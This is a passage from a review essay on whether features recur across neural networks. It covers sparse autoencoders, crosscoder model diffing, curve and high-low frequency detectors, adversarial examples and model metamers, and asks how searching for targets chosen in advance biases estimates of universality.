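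Their main aim was to find differences, but ordinary crosscoders are poor at this. In a simulation with known concepts, every type of crosscoder they tried learned the model-specific concepts later in training than the shared ones. When they compared Llama and Qwen, the 500 most Llama-specific features had an average R of only 0.89, so even these kept some connection to Qwen.

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the crosscoder's feature list for each model, so that the reserved features can rebuild only that model's activations. In the main version for Llama and Qwen, they reserved 5% of the list. Without their having to guess either topic beforehand, this crosscoder found a feature in Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of the Chinese feature,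 and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

In the simulation, the reserved design recovered more of the model-specific concepts but also wrongly labelled some shared ones as specific. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. But neither type of crosscoder can measure what share of features two models have in common, because the ordinary design favours shared features and the reserved design starts with a share that the researchers chose.

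### What researchers still choose

Dictionary size, the number of features an SAE can learn, affects what counts as one feature. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, with 512 features, one feature covered base64. With 4,096 features there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. One of their larger SAEs has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Any estimate of the share of features that recur across models would therefore change with dictionary size, even if the networks stayed the same. A feature might also seem to have no match in another model because that model's SAE split the same concept into different features.

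Bricken and colleagues are more optimistic. They conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs give less detailed summaries of it. If so, the exact size matters less. But nobody knows whether that ideal set exists, and their main SAE gave an incomplete summary, preserving only 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions.

The assumption that few features are active at a time has a similar effect. Squires and Ravikumar give a small example of how the same data can support different lists of concepts. Suppose a measurement shows u half the time and v the other half. One explanation is that two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. Another is that a concept present three-quarters of the time produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while a rarer concept always produces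 v. Both explanations predict the data perfectly, but they differ on which concept is present when the measurement shows v. More data would not help, so researchers have to assume something about what concepts are like, and in an SAE that assumption is built into the loss function.

The training data matters as well. The PLOS ONE feature was very similar in both of Bricken and colleagues' models, and it exists because their training text contains a lot of scientific writing. Lao (2026) makes the broader point in *Position*, a computer vision paper, that unlabeled data still reflects human choices. For example, a web search for cups returns mostly pictures with the handle on the right, because people like to photograph them that way. Every network trained on such pictures could learn the same preference for cups with the handle on the right.

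SAE features do depend partly on the trained network, though, and not only on patterns in the data. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of this SAE's features responded to single words, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. But the test can't show whether a feature would still appear with a different dataset, because the SAEs for the original and shuffled transformers were trained on activations from the same text.

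#### Labelling thousands of features

Nobody can read through hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to label them. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of the tokens that activated a feature and asked for an explanation. They then gave Claude the explanation and new passages, without the activations, and asked it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token. They scored each feature by the rank correlation between predicted and actual activations over 540 tokens. Claude did significantly better on SAE features than on neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanation to judge which tokens a feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

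This test is fairly demanding, because a vague explanation won't predict new activations, and it lets researchers score every feature instead of a few favourites. But a feature gets a high score only if someone can describe its behaviour in words and a language model can apply the description, so the test measures legibility. A feature could score badly because it responds to unrelated things, because its rule takes a page to explain, or because it tracks something people have no word for, and the score doesn't show which. Keeping only high-scoring features would therefore select for legible ones.

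People also choose which features to show. Bricken and colleagues analysed a few features in detail, including ones for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, and described them as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Each involves a distinctive set of characters, so a short program can recognise it. A program to recognise fantasy games, another topic they found, would be much harder to write. All the features they analysed in detail had close matches in the second model. The median of 0.72 covers every feature, but the most thorough evidence comes from features chosen because they were easier to analyse.

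Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that they cherry-picked the model-specific features they describe, and that most others were "not immediately interpretable". Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire on many inputs and respond to several unrelated things. A published list of differences between two models is therefore more informative about the differences people could describe than about the rest.

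### Known and unknown concepts

Enthusiasm for SAEs dropped after two large evaluations in 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help with 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and others on the features of an SAE trained on those activations. The SAE classifiers did no better, even when examples were scarce or mislabelled. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that, across 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did. One method was to ask a language model whether the concept was present. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than SAEs for making a model talk about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

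Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in the ICML paper *Position* that these results concern only tasks in which the researcher names a concept and then tries to detect it or bring it about. SAEs have little to offer on such tasks because their output approximates the model's activations and can't contain more information than they do. Someone with labelled examples can train a classifier on the activations directly.

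Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to finding concepts that nobody has specified. They describe a method that Movva and others developed for finding what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and asks a language model to name them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey also led a 2025 study of a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line, which ended in "rabbit". It would have been hard to guess in advance that the model plans its rhymes.

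Peng and colleagues' distinction explains the split between good and bad results fairly well, though they acknowledge that SAEs have also started to do better with known concepts, for instance when researchers select the right features for steering a model.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a narrow sense. They explain in a footnote that a concept is unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it is the one that answers the question. Someone may understand "surprise" without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. The paper's examples of SAE features are similarly familiar concepts, such as climate change, cats and people named Katie or Kathryn. Peng and colleagues also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, which excludes any feature that can't be described that way.

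SAEs can therefore remove the need to choose targets in advance while doing little to reduce the preference for things people can recognise. Peng and colleagues have a good reason to accept that preference, because a social scientist who wants to understand clicks has no use for a concept that can't be explained. But universality is a claim about what networks represent, so it also covers features that nobody can explain.

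Peng and colleagues also point out that researchers can check any concept an SAE suggests by labelling data for it directly. This catches bad suggestions but can't recover features the SAE missed. For universality, missing features matter most when researchers look for a match in a second network, because a feature may be present in that network's activations even if its SAE contains no match. By then the feature is a known target, and Peng and colleagues' own argument implies that an SAE may not be the best way to find it.

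Jiralerspong and Bricken found signs that some features a crosscoder marks as exclusive to one model are present in both. Without using the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then used the map to transfer the directions of supposedly exclusive features. Claude Opus 4.1 judged how similarly the two models behaved when the researchers added those directions to their activations. For an ordinary crosscoder, many of the features that looked most exclusive produced nearly identical behaviour in both models. The test covered only features that were interpretable and clearly affected what the model wrote, so it doesn't show how often this happens with features that nobody can describe.

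## Are features that people can recognise more likely to recur than those they cannot?

Most of the features that researchers have followed from one network to another are ones that somebody could describe. Such features may recur more often. Regularities in the data, such as animals in photographs and plural nouns in text, could explain both why networks learn the same features and why people have words for them. But researchers may also have chosen to follow features they could describe, since few people would track a neuron through ten networks without being able to say what it does.

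To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare two shares, where R means "recurs in other networks":

P(R | legible) and P(R | illegible)

Case studies of curve detectors and induction heads provide evidence only about features that people can recognise. Estimating what share of the others recur requires a method that tracks features whether or not anyone can describe them. The comparison also divides features into recognisable and unrecognisable ones, but high-low frequency detectors show that a feature can move between these groups.

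### Fifteen puzzling neurons

Olah and colleagues found 15 neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that nobody had predicted. They write that these neurons confused them at first but seem "simple and elegant" in retrospect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) explains what the neurons do, using much the same tests as for curve detectors.

The photographs that excited the neurons most included a hummingbird's tiny head feathers and the latticework of a microphone, both against a blurred background. But the neurons also fired on the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so they don't just detect the edges of objects. The team then drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and rotated them. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all angles.

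The detectors get their strongest inputs from two groups of neurons in an earlier layer, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse texture. A detector has positive weights from the coarse group on one side of its patch and negative weights on the other. The weights from the fine group follow the reverse pattern. All the detectors use the same two groups, with the weights arranged at different angles. In the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to the detectors help to find boundaries, which makes sense because the subject of a photograph is often in focus while the background is not.

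Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found the same fine and coarse components in the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Olah and colleagues had asked for evidence that included matching weights. But the evidence from other networks consists of examples, without counts or scores, as it did for curve detectors in 2020.

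A survey of InceptionV1 done before this work would have had to record these neurons as illegible. Any survey's "illegible" category therefore includes features that nobody has described yet as well as features that nobody could describe. Recurrence may also help make a feature legible, because a researcher who sees the same odd neuron in a second network has more reason to study it. Legible features would then seem to recur more often partly because recurring features get more attention.

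Schubert and colleagues present the detectors as an answer to the worry that researchers can understand only highly intuitive features. The detectors are a fair counterexample, but they were easier to work out than many neurons would be. One layer had 15 of them, all doing the same thing at different angles, and they were close enough to the input for the team to test them with simple drawings. The idea was also partly familiar. As the team points out, photographers already have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus area.

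### A counterpart in mice

Something similar may exist in the mouse cells that tolerate a shift in only part of their field of view. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied these cells in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* by extending Walker and colleagues' method. They used the predictive network to generate 20 images per cell instead of a single most exciting one. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while each evoking at least 85% of the predicted response to the cell's best image. The cell ignores whatever varies among the 20 images.

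In the part of the receptive field where these cells tolerate a shift, any crop of a particular texture worked, but the rest of the field had to contain a fixed pattern. To test this, the team built images with one variable part and one fixed part and showed them to the mice. These images evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31% when the texture filled the whole field. In a random sample of 1,200 cells, about 77% preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part.

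The team also took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and angles. The predictive network predicted that 99.1% of the cells would respond most to a crop that contained a boundary. For 39.2%, only the width of the stripes changed across the best boundary, and for 21.6%, only the angle changed. Simulated simple cells mostly preferred a single set of stripes.

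Ding and colleagues write that their finding in mouse cells "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is striking because their method wasn't designed to look for such detectors. But they drew the parallel afterwards and didn't compare the cells with neurons in an image network. The match is also partial. The mouse cells need a specific pattern in the fixed part and accept many versions of a texture only in the other part. Schubert and colleagues report no test of whether the artificial detectors do the same.

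### Rating the dimensions of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared legibility with recurrence directly. Their 162 models included convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels and some without. They showed every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the second-to-last layer. From these they calculated how similarly the model responded to each pair of photographs, and broke down the resulting table of similarities into 50 dimensions:

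S(i, j) ≈ W(i, 1)·W(j, 1) + W(i, 2)·W(j, 2) + … + W(i, 50)·W(j, 50)

S(i, j) is the similarity of photographs i and j, and W(i, k) is how strongly photograph i belongs to dimension k. W can't be negative, so each dimension is in effect a weighted group of photographs. A food dimension, for example, would have high values for photographs of food.

Because every dimension is a list of values for the same photographs, the team could compare dimensions across models without knowing what they meant. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one-to-one and measured how well each pair agreed:

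agreement = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

Here w and v are the two lists of values. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other models, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The theoretical maximum is 1, but separate runs of the method on the same model typically had an agreement of only about 0.84.

The team then chose 1,059 representative dimensions and asked people whether the 64 photographs with the highest values in each shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions but only 4% of the most universal ones. The pattern also held at three earlier depths in the networks.

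This is the best available evidence that features people can recognise recur more often. The matching covered all 8,100 dimensions, so the result can't be explained by neglect of the features people can't recognise. Similarly, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues found that matched neurons in large vision models were more likely than unmatched ones to respond to a single describable feature.

But most of the difference concerns object concepts. Raters saw a shared object or concept, with or without a shared appearance, in 80% of the most universal dimensions. They saw only a shared appearance, such as a colour or texture, in about 16%, and this share stayed about the same across the range of universality. So dimensions that people could describe only by appearance weren't noticeably more common among the universal ones.

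The ratings are also a rough measure of legibility. A typical rater agreed with the majority label 67% of the time. A person looking at 64 photographs may miss a rule that would become obvious after weeks of study. Someone who saw a hummingbird, a microphone and an MP3 player might easily have answered "neither" for a high-low frequency detector. People can also rate only the features a method finds. Bricken and colleagues' main SAE gave an incomplete summary of its layer, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features stored in superposition.

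An unreliable method could also create the link between recognisability and recurrence. If some dimensions were accidents of the calculation, they would look meaningless to raters and have no partner in other models. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss was almost unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01, so the model-specific dimensions are probably not just noise. Someone who studied only the shared, recognisable dimensions would therefore miss much of what determines which photographs a model treats as alike.

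Mahner and colleagues suggest that legibility and recurrence are linked because the visual world shapes both networks and brains. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that processes objects (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The team also studied nine models that other researchers had adjusted to match human similarity judgments, and the adjustment had made eight of them more universal.

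These results fit the idea of a common cause, but that cause may be people rather than the world itself. People chose the photographs, the 1,854 kinds of object and, for many of the models, the training labels. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images but different tasks, the one trained to classify objects had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal. Mahner and colleagues note that their collection of models favours systems suited to tasks people find useful.

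### Shared dimensions that nobody had to name

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for shared structure without asking anyone to label it. They used principal component analysis to split each layer's activations into dimensions, then tested whether a weighted sum of another network's activations could predict each dimension on 872 photographs:

universality(d) = median over other networks m of r(d, prediction from m)

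Here r is the correlation between the real and predicted values, so a score near 1 means that most other networks contain the information in that dimension. They also tested how well they could predict each dimension from brain scans of eight people looking at the same photographs, and correlated the two scores:

| Networks compared | What differs between them | Dimensions | Correlation between universality and similarity to the brain |
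|---|---|---|---|
| 20 image classifiers | Random starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 |
| 19 image classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 |
| 9 networks of one design | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 |
| 20 untrained networks | Random weights | 9,413 | 0.84 |

In all three groups of trained networks, most dimensions scored close to 0, and a small minority were shared by nearly all the networks. Dimensions that resembled brain activity but occurred in only a few networks were rare. Some of the correlation arises because the dimensions along which activations vary most tend to score highly on both measures. After Chen and Bonner allowed for this, the correlations in the trained groups fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

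Chen and Bonner's method used no labels, so their study shows that researchers can find shared structure without naming a target. Their visualisations show that the universal dimensions include high-level, meaningful properties as well as simple image statistics. But they did not have people rate the dimensions, so the study doesn't show how much of the shared structure people can't recognise. Similarity to the brain can't settle this either, since a dimension could match activity in the visual cortex without anybody having a word for it.

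Features can recur without being learned. Chen and Bonner found that some dimensions recurred in all 20 of their untrained networks. They attribute this to regularities in the photographs, which produce similar activations even when they pass through random filters. These shared dimensions resembled brain activity much less than those in trained networks did. Mahner and colleagues' untrained networks scored close to 0 for universality, but their score measures agreement with trained models and requires a single matching dimension, whereas Chen and Bonner allow any weighted sum of dimensions.

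### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that fool a network, provide better evidence of shared but illegible features. Researchers had often treated them as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue instead that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what is in the picture. They call a feature f useful if its value tends to agree with the correct label y, which is either 1 or −1:

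average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

for some ρ above 0. The feature is also robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to the image. A useful feature that doesn't survive this is non-robust.

To test whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, the team built a training set with labels that looked wrong. They took a photograph, chose another category for it, and changed the pixels very slightly until a standard network put it in that category. Then they gave the photograph the new label. A picture of a dog might still look exactly like a dog to a person, but its label would be "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they picked the new category at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, so that all dogs might become cats:

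| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs cats and so mislabel ordinary photographs of dogs. The network trained under this rule still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something invisible that also helps with ordinary photographs. With random labels, some of the accuracy may have come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened. Gabriel Goh found this effect, but it was small.

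To find out whether networks share these features, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to make a ResNet-50 misclassify them according to a fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled networks of that architecture trained on ordinary images. This suggests that the networks rely on similar invisible patterns. The evidence is fairly indirect, since it comes from only five architectures and doesn't identify the same individual feature in two networks. Non-robust features also aren't necessarily illegible, because a feature could be easy to describe and still change its value after a small alteration to the image.

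*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposed that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. Adversarial examples made using networks that resist small changes to their input fooled other networks more often than examples made using ordinary networks. The difference was largest when the goal was to make the other network choose a particular wrong category. But the examples became less effective again when the networks used to make them were even more robust.

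Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features remain useful when networks learn in a different way. They built one set of images that contained only robust features and another that contained only non-robust ones, taking both from networks trained on labels. They then trained networks on each set by four methods: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. Finally, they measured how well a simple classifier could sort images from what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy after training on ordinary images. For each kind of feature they reported the lowest result across the four methods:

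| Features in the training images | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Non-robust features worked well for networks trained with labels but badly for networks trained without them. The team concluded that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another.

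These results narrow the claim without refuting it, because Ilyas and colleagues had tested only networks that learn from labels. The results fit the weak version of universality, in which networks trained under the same constraints arrive at similar features. They don't rule out that networks trained to fill in hidden patches share their own features that people can't recognise, since the team took its non-robust features only from networks trained on labels. However, the team's robust features also came from such networks, and those carried over much better.

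### Images that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found structure that people cannot recognise and that networks seem not to share. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), they generated images that a network treats like a given photograph although they may look nothing like it. They recorded the photograph's activations at one stage of the network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same activations. Every later stage then responds almost identically too, so the network puts the image in the same category as the photograph. They called these images model metamers, and kept only those that the network put in the right category and whose activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random photographs match each other.

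They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers that matched an early stage were often still recognisable, but people did worse with later stages, until they were close to guessing. This happened with all ten networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger collections of images. Many of the late-stage images looked like noise, and the team found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. People also struggled to recognise late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels and from two networks trained to recognise speech. Changes to the training or design made some metamers easier to recognise, but those from late stages were still much harder than natural images.

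A metamer shows what a network ignores, not what any one feature detects. But if a late layer responds identically to a dog and to something like static, its features can't depend only on what a person would recognise as a dog. If other networks had learned the same features, they should also classify the static as a dog. Feather and colleagues found that the better other networks recognised a metamer, the more likely people were to recognise it. They concluded that each network ignores some differences that people and other networks don't.

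This link between legibility and recurrence doesn't depend on anyone's description of a feature, because people only had to name the object they saw, not describe what a neuron does. But both the people and the networks were naming objects from categories that people had chosen, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained for other purposes.

The invisible patterns in adversarial examples seem to recur across networks trained on labels, while the quirks behind metamers mostly don't, although people can't make sense of either. One explanation is that recurrence depends on whether a feature helps with the training task. A faint pattern that predicts the right category helps every network trained on the same labels. Training doesn't similarly push networks to treat the same static as a dog, because static doesn't appear in their training photographs. Features that people can recognise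 would then recur more often mainly because people design the tasks and write the labels, so the features that help are often ones that people also use.

If that explanation is right, networks trained on tasks that have little to do with human categories should share features that people can't recognise. Mahner and colleagues' method could test this, because it matches dimensions before anyone tries to label them. They say an important next step is to test with images that have little relevance to people, but a good test would also need networks trained for purposes that have little to do with what people see.

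## How much of the case for universality depends on targets chosen in advance?

Much of what researchers know about individual universal features depends on searches for features they had named in advance, but little of what they know about how common such features are does. The table sorts the main studies by how they chose their targets. "Particular" refers to the claim that one specific feature recurs across networks, and "general" to the claim that features in general do.

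| Study | Prespecified | Familiar | Legible | Share of the network searched | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, curve detectors | yes, after InceptionV1 | yes | yes | Not reported outside InceptionV1 | Particular |
| Schubert and colleagues, high-low frequency detectors | yes, after InceptionV1 | no | yes | Not reported outside InceptionV1 | Particular |
| Stolfo and colleagues, entropy neurons | yes, after GPT-2 | no | yes | Neurons in the last layer | Particular |
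| Olsson and colleagues, induction heads | yes | yes | yes | Every attention head, no neurons | Particular |
| Trott, previous-token heads | yes | yes | yes | Every attention head, no neurons | Particular, mainly for timing |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, flattery | yes | yes | yes | One middle layer per model | Particular |
| Chughtai and colleagues, group operations | yes, as a complete list | yes | yes | Whole network, checked against the list | General, weak version, for these tasks |
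| Li, Yosinski and colleagues, image networks | no | mixed | mixed | Every unit in the layers compared | General, in part |
| *Rosetta Neurons* | no | mostly | yes, named by eye | All neurons, but only matches shared with a generator | Particular, for about 50 concepts |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial patterns | no | no | no | Whole network at once, no single features | Neither directly |
| Gurnee and colleagues, GPT-2 neurons | no | mostly, once labelled | mostly, once labelled | Every feed-forward neuron | Particular for 1–4% of neurons; against general for the rest |
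| Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, larger models | no | mixed | scored afterwards | Every neuron compared | Against general, increasingly with size |
| Bricken and colleagues, SAE features | no | mixed | mixed | 4,096 features from one layer | General, for two copies of one small model |
| Lan and colleagues, SAE features | no | mixed | yes, after filtering | A filtered subset of matched features | General, for features tied to words |
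| Mahner and colleagues, 162 vision models | no | mixed | rated by people | 50 dimensions of a late layer | General, in part |
| Chen and Bonner, vision networks | no | not tested | not tested | Main dimensions of each layer | General for a small minority of dimensions |

The first seven rows list studies in which researchers chose a target in advance. Six of those studies support only the particular claim. Chughtai and colleagues could go further because their list of candidates was complete.

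Without those seven rows, the evidence would lose most of its detail about mechanisms, including the weights that build a curve detector and the two heads that carry out induction. It would still show that separately trained networks contain some units that respond to the same inputs, and that most individual neurons have no close partner, which no targeted search could have found.

Without the labels that people added after searching, the case for universality would lose Gurnee and colleagues' neuron families and the names of the concepts in *Rosetta Neurons*. It would still have the correlations, the shared dimensions and the invisible patterns behind adversarial examples, since measuring them doesn't require anyone to recognise anything.

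### What a targeted search leaves open

A targeted search can be right about everything it covers and still leave the overall rate of recurrence almost unknown. Suppose researchers can search for a share p of a network's features, and a share u of those recur in other networks. Let s be the share that recur among the features they can't search for. The overall share is

U = pu + (1 − p)s

Nobody has measured s, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so

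pu ≤ U ≤ pu + (1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and u = 0.95, the overall share lies between 4.75% and 99.75%. With p = 0.6 and the same u, it lies between 57% and 97%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or u for a large network.

The range is 1 − p wide whatever the value of u, so testing the same targets in more networks doesn't narrow it.

Researchers who find most of their targets can build a case for general universality if they search widely enough, but they can't build one against it. To show that more than half of all features recur, they need pu to be above 0.5, which at u = 0.95 means searching for at least 53% of features. To show that fewer than half recur, they need p(1 − u) to be above 0.5, which is impossible at u = 0.95. If they also drop the targets they fail to find, u stays high.

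The range is still generous because it treats u as the true rate among all the features researchers could search for, whereas they usually test the ones they most expect to find. They also test a limited set of networks. Trott compares this with cognitive science, where researchers studied English speakers from Western, industrialised countries far more than other people. He argues that the models available for study exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they aren't a representative sample of the models that could exist.

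#### Counting features

The share of features that a search covers depends on how features are counted. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 200 form 20 families of ten and the other 800 each do something different. A researcher who can search for every family and nothing else covers 20% of the neurons. If each family counts as one feature, the same search covers 20 of 820 features, or 2.4%. The range for U is 80 percentage points wide under the first count and almost 98 under the second.

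There may be a correct way to count features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a language model represents any text as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a large fixed set. They also assume that the weights can be recovered from the sum, and that texts combine the features in enough different ways. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other set describes the activations exactly with fewer features per text, and that any smaller set must use at least twice as many features on some texts. They call the features in the original set atoms.

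Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. She could invent one word for the pair, but then she would need a second word that removes the sidewalk to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

The proof doesn't show that real models meet the assumptions, so the researchers worked out what SAEs should find if the assumptions hold. An SAE too small to learn every atom should learn the most common ones in its training text, and a larger SAE should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis,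 the shared portion was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a stable count, though about 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs lacked a match in at least one larger size. The SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same embedding model, so the results don't show whether atoms recur across networks. The theory also implies that SAEs have their own streetlight effect, because they favor features that are common in the training text. If common features are also the most likely to recur across networks, a small SAE will make a network's features look more universal than they are.

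#### Narrowing the range

A search without targets chosen in advance raises p, the share of features examined, and so narrows the range of possible values for the universal share. Gurnee and colleagues compared every neuron in GPT-2 medium, so p was 1 for single neurons and the range shrank to a single figure, about 1.3%. The remaining uncertainty was where to set the cut-off for a match. For features spread over many neurons, p is still below 1 by an unknown amount, because nobody knows what share of the features an SAE has found.

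Researchers could also narrow the range by testing a random sample. If they drew 100 features from a complete list and found that 30 recurred, the usual 95% interval would run from about 21% to 39%, even if the list had a million entries. They would learn far less about the rest from twenty hand-picked features that all recurred. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability methods, similarly recommends testing methods on tasks chosen at random or for their difficulty, instead of on tasks that show the methods at their best. But random sampling requires a complete list, which exists for neurons and not yet for features.

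### What the critics object to

In the best-known early criticism of how researchers choose their evidence, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relied too heavily on intuition and attractive pictures. Someone looking through visualisations can pick the convincing ones without meaning to, or see in them what they already believed, as in a Rorschach test.

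Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. Other researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many of these methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which contains no information about the network, and people found the maps convincing because people notice edges too.

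Leavitt and Morcos also think that showing a neuron exists is a weak result. They trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding selectively to one category of image. The networks hardly needed this selectivity, and some performed better with less of it. So a neuron for one category could appear in ten networks without any of them depending on it. They tested only selectivity for whole categories, though, and networks may well depend more on curve detectors.

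Bereska and Gavves later used Casper's phrase "streetlight interpretability" for work that studies AI systems only where they are easiest to interpret, such as in toy models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, applies the streetlight comparison to circuits. It argues that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to find the circuit for an arbitrary task. Attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

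More recent papers question how representative the published examples are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found many features whose automatic labels didn't match what the features did, and warns that the features in prominent demonstrations may be unrepresentative. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that many studies don't check whether their findings hold across architectures, datasets and tasks. A claim of universality requires that check.

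Most of these objections concern how researchers choose and test hypotheses, not the use of hypotheses itself. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this with four versions of one claim, from very weak to strong. The weak version predicts only that feature-selective neurons exist. The strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for something like curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction that, if networks rely more on directions spread across neurons, removing a curve direction should reduce accuracy more than removing single curve neurons.

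A search for curve detectors is a targeted search for a feature that is familiar and easy to interpret. It would be a good test of whether curve detectors matter in a network, and researchers could repeat it in other networks, but it wouldn't show how often other features recur.

### What naming a target in advance protects

One advantage of naming a target in advance is that the search can fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, argues for fixing numerical pass marks before the analysis. A claim that misses its mark has then failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one. The study credits three of its most useful results to such failures, including the discovery that a popular shortcut for estimating a component's effect ran opposite to the measured effects late in training.

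Olah et al. and Olsson et al. set no such criteria, so it is less clear what would have counted as failure. Even with a criterion, a failure counts only against the claim that this particular feature recurs. It would also count against the general claim of universality if researchers had chosen the feature without regard to whether it was likely to pass, but they rarely choose features that way.

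Targeted searches are also better at finding rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a million would appear about five times in a sample of 5 million tokens, the size that Nandan and colleagues used. But a researcher who knows what the feature responds to can write a thousand examples.

She also makes fewer comparisons, so she is less likely to be fooled by chance. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 5% while testing one named feature against all 98,304 neurons of GPT-2 medium, each test can have an error rate of about 1 in 2 million. If every neuron in one copy is compared with every neuron in another, that rate falls to about 1 in 190 billion. More text can compensate for the stricter threshold when a feature is common, but a rare feature provides few observations. *High-Dimensional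 Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, asks statisticians to develop better corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

An SAE can also miss a feature because of the text it was trained on. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-style text had one. Someone who used SAEs trained on general text to match features between two models might conclude that refusal doesn't recur across them. A researcher with labelled refusals could instead train a classifier directly on the activations, an approach that Peng and colleagues consider better suited to known concepts.

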